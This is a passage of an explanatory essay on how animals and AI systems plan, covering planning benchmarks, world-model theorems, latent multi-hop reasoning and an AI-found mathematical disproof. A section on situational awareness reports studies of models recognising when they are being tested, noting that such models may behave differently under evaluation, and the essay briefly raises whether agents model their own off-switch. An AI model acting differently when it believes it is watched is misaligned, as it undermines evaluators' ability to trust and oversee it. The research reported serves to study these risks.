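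The task stays within one domain, since every link is a key that opens a box and everything relevant is in view. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the chain from a squirrel eating a nut to having young months later, which passes through digestion, stored fat, surviving the winter, mating and inheritance. He argues that only humans can imagine a chain that long and varied.

A later experiment suggests that apes plan unreliably even within one domain. For *A novel test of planning ability* (2013), Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell built a box with eight rotating paddles on three levels and put a piece of food on one paddle. Bonobos and orangutans could turn the paddles to roll the food down towards four exits, only one of which was open. The food rolled away quickly, so a wrong turn was hard to correct.

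When the apes had to turn one or two other paddles before the one holding the food, both species did poorly. When they could start with the paddle holding the food, most managed sequences of up to three turns. Tecwyn and colleagues suggest that the apes may have found it hard to resist going straight for the food. If so, some of the failures were due to poor self-control, and the apes may have been better at planning than their scores indicate.

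Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he knew of no species outside the primates that could do Döhl's task. *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* probably describes the closest test in birds. Goffin's cockatoos faced a box with a piece of cashew behind a window. Five locks (a pin, a screw, a bolt, a wheel and a bar) held it shut, and each one blocked the next. One bird opened all five without a demonstration. The locks required more varied actions than Döhl's keys but less foresight, because a bird that kept working on whatever moved would eventually get to the nut.

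### How language models plan

A language model is trained to predict text and has no built-in search procedure like AlphaZero's. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models bigger would not be enough to produce general intelligence.

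Early tests supported these doubts. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on small planning puzzles, many about stacking blocks, and GPT-4 solved only about 12% on average. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. A model can use this chain of thought to write down subgoals, try a step, and go back if it fails.

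Models also do some planning without writing it down. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. So the model had chosen the end of the line first and then found words that led up to it, much as in backward chaining. This is direct evidence of planning towards a future result, but only over a few words in one small task.

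*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the most informative recent test of longer plans. The test covers eight domains from an international planning competition, including stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages, with 45 new tasks in each. Every task is written in a formal language that lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. Some tasks involve hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps, whereas a common earlier test stopped at 5 blocks and 16 steps.

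The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers compared them with conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per task. They also ran a second version of the tasks, in which they replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
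|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training aimed at reasoning, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that size alone would not be enough. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. If mistakes are independent, a model can make at most about one mistake in 290 steps to complete even a 200-step plan without error half the time.

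The random names show how far the models rely on associations between words. With them, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 about 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought. It often recognised four of the domains anyway from their structure, for example by identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle game Sokoban. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never recognised, the same drop as in the four it did, so familiarity doesn't explain its success.

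The chains of thought also show how Gemini reduces the search. In the block tasks, it often moves every block to the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Having every block on the table is a waypoint that works from any starting arrangement and avoids the interference in Sussman's puzzle. The plan may be longer than necessary, but any plan that worked passed the test. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they solve some of these tasks within seconds on a single processor, while the models need far more computing power.

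Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had uneven results. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and 44 of 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, it solved 15, while the best conventional planner solved 22. It was furthest behind the conventional planners at directing a team of planetary rovers that have to travel, collect samples, take pictures and send back data, where it solved 16 tasks and the best planner solved 34. This domain combines more kinds of work than any of the other seven, although a single set of rules governs all of it.

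In all eight domains, the task description lists every action and every relevant fact, and the actions change only what their descriptions state. This removes Fodor's problem, so the test measures search. Someone who wants milk has no such list and must think of the chess tournament before they can include it in a search.

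## Must a general planner have a model of its world?

Unless a planner is given the effects of every action, as in some tests, it has to learn them from experience or from what it has read. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They also proved that an outsider can reconstruct that model from the agent's choices.

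### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a simple kind of environment, a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P, which depends only on s and a, not on earlier events. The full set of these probabilities is the transition function. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function with a limited error.

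A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, whether now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the length of the sequence is the combined goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by repairing a machine in a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent follows a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. If the best possible policy would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 has to reach it with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. This requirement, called the regret bound, has to hold for every goal up to a maximum depth n.

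### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets on a single transition. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of winning any chess tournament it enters, and that an examiner wants to find this figure from the agent's behaviour. The examiner sets a goal with two alternatives:

- take action A first, then enter ten tournaments and win at most k of them
- take action B first, then enter ten tournaments and win more than k of them.

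The agent cannot lose on purpose, because in this environment entering a tournament is a single action with a fixed chance of success. A and B can be any two actions, since they only commit the agent to one alternative and it can always get back to the tournament afterwards.

| k | Chance of at most k wins | Chance of more than k wins | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | B |
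| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | B |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | B |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | A |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | A |

An agent that always chooses correctly switches from B to A at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, matching the true 30%. The match is partly luck, because any true probability between about 26% and 35% would produce the same switch. More attempts narrow this range.

An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. With δ = 0.4, it can pick an alternative only if its chance of success is at least 60% of the better one's. It could switch one step early, at k = 2, because 38.3 is 62% of 61.7, but it could not switch at k = 1 or wait until k = 4. The examiner recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

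### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. Each attempt adds two to the depth of the goal and the opening action adds one, so 50 attempts need a depth of 101. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.068, which puts the estimate between 23% and 37%.

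| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.205 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Unlikely events are an exception. For an event with a 1% chance, the permitted error is larger than 1%, so an agent can stay within that error and still treat the event as impossible.

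### Agents with one step or one goal

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that none is possible for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For the proof, they consider a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for a one-step goal, so the agent's choices are compatible with those effects having any probability from 0 to 1.

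An agent that pursues a single goal over many steps also needs much less than a full model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an observer who knows nothing about an environment gains exactly n log m bits about it by learning which fixed policy earns the most reward there. Here n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the transition function of such an environment can contain 1,900 independent probabilities. A program trained only to win at Pong can therefore play perfectly while encoding very little of how its world works.

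### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They let agents explore at random for 500 to 10,000 steps and trained ten agents at each level of experience. With goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.171 on average for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Increasing the depth to 600 made almost no difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

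Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance on the test goals.

However, the researchers had built all these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiments show that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents trained without an explicit model end up with one.

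### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would do at least half as well as the best policy and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser: in the example with a 30% chance, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.068 to about 0.113.

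The result for hidden states covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has happened to make all the required attempts, and it may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less. Most practical tasks have at least one of these features, which limits how far the extension applies to real agents.

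Nayebi's version handles observations more directly, using bets about what the agent will see next. For example, a car rental website may look the same before and after the prize money arrives, but a booking will probably succeed only afterwards. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two situations must bet badly in at least one of them. So if the test includes such cases, the agent must remember the payment to perform well on average.

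Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less general, at least if it doesn't randomise. In the original proof, the agent has to handle goals such as "at most 3 wins in 10", a single goal that covers 176 sequences of wins and losses. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as winning once or losing several times in a row. With a 30% chance of winning, one win (30%) is less likely than three straight losses (34%) but more likely than four (24%). If the agent chooses correctly in both cases, the examiner learns that its chance of winning is between about 28% and 32%.

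### Goals that span two domains

A state can include facts from several domains. Suppose it records whether the agent has money and whether it has a car, and the agent can ask a rental company for a car. The request succeeds 95% of the time if the agent has money and never if it doesn't. An examiner can offer the agent bets on whether the request will succeed in each situation, and an agent that does well on these bets must encode how money changes the chance of success. In general, an agent that is reliable on multi-step goals spanning two domains must encode how events in one change what happens in the other.

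Reliability within each domain is not enough. An agent might play tournaments well and drive well without ever facing a goal that depends on renting a car. Nayebi emphasises that a test can only force an agent to make the distinctions that the test's tasks depend on.

The theorem also leaves out some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan perfectly without encoding which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. It might encode that a trophy and prize money arrive together after a final, but not whether one causes the other. That knowledge matters if the rules change, for instance if a sponsor withdraws the money but the organisers still award the trophy. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have a causal model.

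The theorem does not cover irreversible events, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks that assumption, and the examiner could not repeat it ten times. The theorem therefore does not show whether a capable agent must model its own off-switch, the case Yudkowsky cared about most.

Real agents also perform unevenly. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state cannot keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get arbitrarily deep. One reason is that small losses compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 steps does only 37% as well as possible overall.

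Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time and certify only those where the agent performs well. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where the agent's model had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper. The researchers chose the places by the accuracy of the model, so this result is unsurprising, but it illustrates that a plan needs an accurate model only of the steps it uses. In the plan to buy milk, a mistake about what it takes to rent a car would make the plan fail, but a mistake about trains would do no harm. The check also has a practical drawback, because it needs the true probability from a simulator or reliable data.

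### The case for doing without a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. On this view, a system that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them can behave intelligently without an internal model of them. Model-free learning similarly trains an agent to choose good actions without a separate part, like the one MuZero learned, that predicts their results. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has produced agents with a wide range of skills, such as Gato, but conclude that no model-free approach can produce a fully general agent.

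The theorem concerns the information in the policy, not how the agent stores or uses it. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, although it would never predict anything. Nobody could build such a table for deep goals, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A practical agent has to compress the information. Predicting results and planning from them is one way to do so, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only way.

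The proof also does not rule out Brooks's view for many ordinary tasks. Its bets force the agent to commit before seeing any results. Some real decisions are like this, such as whether to pay a tournament's entry fee, and a rule of thumb that handled all of them well would have to encode the same probabilities as a forecast. When an agent can see the results of its actions, correct itself and try again, simple reactions may be good enough.

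The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use the term for anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a world model implicitly. Zhu holds that an agent can learn to act without explicit modelling, but that acting well often requires it to capture the relevant parts of its environment in some form.

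### Evidence from language models

Zhu explains how a language model could pick up such knowledge just by predicting text. Stories that describe an action and then its result give the model practice in predicting consequences, while those that describe a situation and then what somebody did about it give it practice in choosing actions. Training on interactive tasks can strengthen both skills.

Researchers have found traces of this knowledge inside models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks of the type used for language can represent the state of a game or the geographical coordinates of places. It also cites studies in which models lost track of changing states, failed at multi-step causal reasoning, or broke down after small changes to a problem's structure. The theorem also requires more than a representation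 of the present state, since a planner has to predict how its actions would change that state.

A model can predict well without having found the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that was trained on planetary orbits and then tested on how it generalised from small amounts of new data. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. The model was specialised, so the result does not transfer directly to general-purpose models. It does show that the theorem's definition of a world model is easy to meet, since a system that accurately predicts the next position comes close to satisfying it, even if its knowledge would be of little use for planning a space launch.

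Another approach is to ask language models to write a world model that a computer can run. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports this test on five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 135 game models they wrote, 134 ran, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The average similarity score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match, and the most common error was adding structure that the reference lacked. On open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid world models in all 27 cases, while the other three did so in 16 or 17.

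The low similarity scores may exaggerate the problem, because a world model with unnecessary extra states can still make correct predictions. What a language model writes down may also differ from the knowledge it uses when it acts. But even the two most reliable language models differed on something as basic as whether to include chance. In the situations where the researchers compared them, Claude Opus 5 included it in 10 of its 11 world models and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1 of 11.

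Some researchers accept that language models will not be complete world models and try to use them as partial ones. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proposes building partial models around affordances, the actions a situation makes possible, so that an agent has less to search through. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that an agent can plan reliably with a model that is accurate only in places.

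A cross-domain plan also needs a model of the world that stays consistent as one event leads to another. *World Agent* (2026) tests this by having a language model keep a simulated world running. In one part of the test, the model has to turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to the world, while respecting cause, timing and simultaneous events. In the other, it sees only part of the world and has to predict what will happen and act towards a goal. All eight models tested scored steadily lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all were weakest at checking causal relations.

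## Joining facts that were learned separately

Yudkowsky's phone-signal plan depends on facts from different fields, including that memory hardware gives off radio waves and that phones connect to the internet. A large language model's training data probably contains all of these facts, but in different documents, and the model can learn each one without ever putting them together.

The way these models learn explains both their broad knowledge and this gap. A single network learns to predict the next piece of text in documents on almost every subject, so it has to store facts about radio to predict radio manuals and facts about car rental to predict rental agreements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), described this as asking models to memorise the internet. He thinks they memorise much better than people do and sometimes retain a lot of detail after a single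 update.

Storing a fact helps a model predict the documents that mention it. Combining two facts helps only if some document depends on the combination, and most combinations appear in no document. Suppose the training text covers a million things and links each to 100 others. That makes 100 million facts but 10 billion two-step chains, because each of the 100 leads to 100 more. A model that could only repeat chains it had read would miss nearly all of them, so a model has to work them out when it needs them.

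### Two-hop questions

The simplest test of this ability gives a model two facts, that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and asks what A leads to. For example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes one hop from the song to John Lennon, who is the bridge between the two facts, and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A model that writes a chain of thought can write Lennon's name and then answer an ordinary one-step question. If it has to answer immediately, it must make both hops internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

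A correct answer doesn't prove that the model joined the facts, since it may have read a sentence about both Ono and the song. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) therefore looked inside the model for signs of the intermediate step, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 combinations of facts, such as the mother of a song's singer. The researchers checked whether mentioning the song made the model's internal activity point more strongly to the singer, and whether that in turn affected the answer. They found substantial evidence for the first step but weaker evidence for the second. Success depended heavily on the kind of fact. In up to 23% of the combinations, models seemed to take both steps in more than 80% of cases.

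A model may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then name the piece when given the composer, but did no better than chance at naming the composer when given the piece. The problem goes away if the fact is in the prompt. The reversal curse could hinder backward chaining, because the training text may have led only from the cause to the result.

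### Facts from separate documents

Invented facts also make a cleaner test of joining, because no model can have read the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the finished models further on a small, specific set of text.

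For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn the procedure. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The researchers then asked the two-hop questions about those 243. All four models recalled the single facts and did well when they could write out the bridge, but they scored at chance without a chain of thought.

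The result changed when the researchers changed where the facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same document | above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | above chance |
| One invented, one from the model's original training | about 20% |

In the last case, Llama 3 learned facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and then had to say who created that language. It knew the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always joined the facts it knew. It scored 20%, which means it joined them less than a third of the time. But no shortcut could have produced that score, so the result is good evidence that a model can join separately learned facts without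 writing anything down.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from where the facts were stored. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores the fact about Russ in layer 20 and the fact about Hay in layer 10, it retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, but the models scored much lower than that. When the researchers trained lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second, accuracy stayed at chance. They suspected that a model represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer than when it has to look up a fact about Hay.

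### Why the second hop fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the problem in a small eight-layer network trained from scratch on an artificial world of symbols. Its training data included every fact on its own, plus two-hop questions that used only some of the facts. The researchers then tested the network on four kinds of new two-hop questions.

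| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | perfect after long training |
| Seen only alone | Used in two-hop training | improved late in training |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only alone | near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | near chance |

Whether the network failed depended only on the second fact's history in training. By the fifth layer, the network had usually identified the bridge, the symbol that links the two facts. To show that the bridge was usable, Zhang and colleagues replaced its internal representation with one taken from a different fact about the same symbol. Late in training, the network still gave the right answer after this swap, so it had learned to represent a symbol in much the same way wherever it appeared.

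The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up facts that appear only in single-hop questions, which they must do to answer a two-hop question.

Two remedies worked. In one, the researchers trained the upper layers to look up the missing facts, without showing the model any more two-hop questions. In the other, they used a looped transformer that ran the same four layers twice, so the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first. A chain of thought has a similar effect, because once the model has written "Hay", the name goes back into the bottom layer as input.

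### Scores of newer models

The latest part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of controlled training experiments, suggests that latent joining develops late in ordinary training. One test puts people's birth years in the prompt. Every model scored at least 99.1% when it could read the year directly, but most stayed near random guessing when the year was available only through a second person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

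The leading commercial models are much larger, and their scores have risen quickly. A typical question about real facts is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which some famous person died. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions in a set of this kind. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. Some of this performance depended on padding the prompt with a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Without the padding, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

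In 2026, Subramani asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 24 longer questions, again without a chain of thought. Four of them end with the same three steps: find the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The first of these questions gives the capital, Belgrade, and each of the others starts one step further back.

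| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade is the last capital | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a German city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question and is weak evidence of how it would do on others of the same length. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani had made up many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers.

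Astra is a looped transformer, the design that solved the problem in Zhang's small network. Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the difference is due to looping. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers looping a tiny change to the architecture and doubts that it explains much of Astra's performance.

The ability to join facts silently matters less for planning than one might think from these scores, because an agent can usually write its reasoning down. Even the models that scored at chance in Balesni's experiment joined the same facts when they could write out their reasoning. Silent joining mainly determines how much of a model's planning happens outside its written reasoning.

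### Inferring what no document states

A model can also combine evidence from many training documents to infer something that none of them states on its own. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt.

In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only as City 50337. Each document gave a single distance, and none named the city or its country. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one out. For example, a city about 1,050 km from Madrid, 880 km from Berlin and 2,100 km from Athens must be Paris. The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no chain of thought. The models could identify it as Paris and use this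 to answer further questions, such as ones about the food there.

The same group trained models on the results of single coin flips, and the models could then identify whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write out the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable overall, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

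Here the models did combine separate documents, unlike in Balesni's experiments, but the two tasks differ. Training on each distance pushed the network to adjust how it represented City 50337, and representing it as Paris made all the distances easier to predict. In Balesni's data, learning where Hay was born did not make the fact about Russ easier to predict.

### Facts about the model itself

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It covers much of what Yudkowsky called big-picture strategic awareness, and researchers can test parts of it by asking the model questions.

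A model can acquire such knowledge by joining separate facts. In another experiment from 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One document might say that a company called Latent makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another that Pangolin replies in German. When a prompt addressed the model as Latent's chatbot, the model sometimes answered in German, although its training included no example of Pangolin doing so. This worked only if the training data expressed each fact in many ways.

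The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues released in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model for facts about itself, such as which company made it or whether it can affect physical objects. Others ask it to predict its own output, recognise its own writing, or follow an instruction that depends on knowing that it is a language model. One category asks whether a piece of text comes from a test or from ordinary use. All 16 models tested beat chance. Claude 3 Opus did best, but on some tasks it scored far below people who answered as if they were a language model.

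Researchers have focused most on whether models recognise tests, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

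Models also mention such suspicions without being asked. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an automated audit in which the model remarked in about 13% of conversations that it might be in a test. That figure only roughly indicates how often it recognised a test, since it could suspect one without mentioning it, or mention one out of habit.

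### Connections nobody has asked about

A two-hop question specifies which facts the model must join. Planners and scientists usually have no such question, so they must first notice that two facts belong together. In the 1980s, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, developed a method for finding such pairs.

Swanson had read that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Other researchers had reported that blood tended to be unusually viscous in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up, often in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. In 1986 Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The idea followed from published work, but nobody seemed to have published it. A 1989 controlled trial of 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks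 in people with the primary form of the syndrome, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

His method went roughly as follows:

1. Choose a problem C, such as a disease, and collect the papers about it.
2. List the conditions B that those papers connect with C, such as viscous blood.
3. Search other papers for things A that affect any of those conditions.
4. Discard every A that people already discuss together with C.
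5. Read the papers on what is left and judge which links are worth testing.

By 1988 Swanson had used the approach to link magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven separate intermediate conditions. He later developed software with Neil Smalheiser to produce the lists, but people still had to judge them. If a disease has 100 associated conditions and each of those has 100 possible influences, step 3 can give 10,000 candidates, most of them worthless. Fish oil was an unusually good candidate because several of its effects supported the same conclusion.

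Language models seem well suited to this work because they are trained on both groups of papers, so the two sets of specialists don't have to meet. The clearest case of a model finding such a link, however, comes from mathematics.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid so that some longer distance became the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 others at distance 1. It has 8 at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2², and 16 at √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². At √1105 it has 32.

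The number of neighbours doubles here because each step multiplies in another suitable prime (5, then 13, then 17). But the distance grows too, so the grid needs many more points before most of them have all their neighbours inside it. The total is n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, and most experts agreed.

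On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder, this is a gain of roughly 1% in pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. The exact answer is still open, because the best known upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), which would allow a gain of 26% per doubling.

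OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or for this problem, and gave it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions. The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary numbers. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, explains the proof.

The starting point was a familiar grid, in which each point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and number theorists know many larger systems like them, called number fields. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The field of the Gaussian integers has degree 2.

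The model kept the size of the region fixed and moved through a sequence of fields of ever higher degree, whereas the obvious generalisation is to choose one other field and take more and more of its points. To see why this helps, suppose that each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. After f steps there are n = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours, so the number of pairs grows like n^1.1, and the exponent does not fall towards 1 as n grows. The real multipliers give a much smaller gain. A simplified version of the proof in the companion paper raises the exponent by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

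The proof needs three things to make this work:

- It needs many elements of absolute value 1, because these become the unit distances. In a field of high degree, one prime such as 101 splits into many factors, and these can combine in an enormous number of ways. The proof sorts the combinations into a limited number of classes. Dividing combinations that fall in the same class leads to the elements it needs.
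- It needs fields in which the number of classes, and the spacing of the points, do not grow fast enough to cancel the gain. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies endless towers of such fields.
- It has to get back to the plane. The points first exist in a space of many dimensions, and the proof keeps only one complex coordinate of each, which gives a point on a plane.

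### How surprising experts found the connection

The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive but differed over how unexpected the link was. Noga Alon, who works on such problems, was surprised that the conjecture was false at all, and called the use of number theory elegant and clever. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was very surprised at first but less so after learning that the proof generalised Erdős's own grid. Arul Shankar thought the proof was extremely ingenious, but that a human might have written it.

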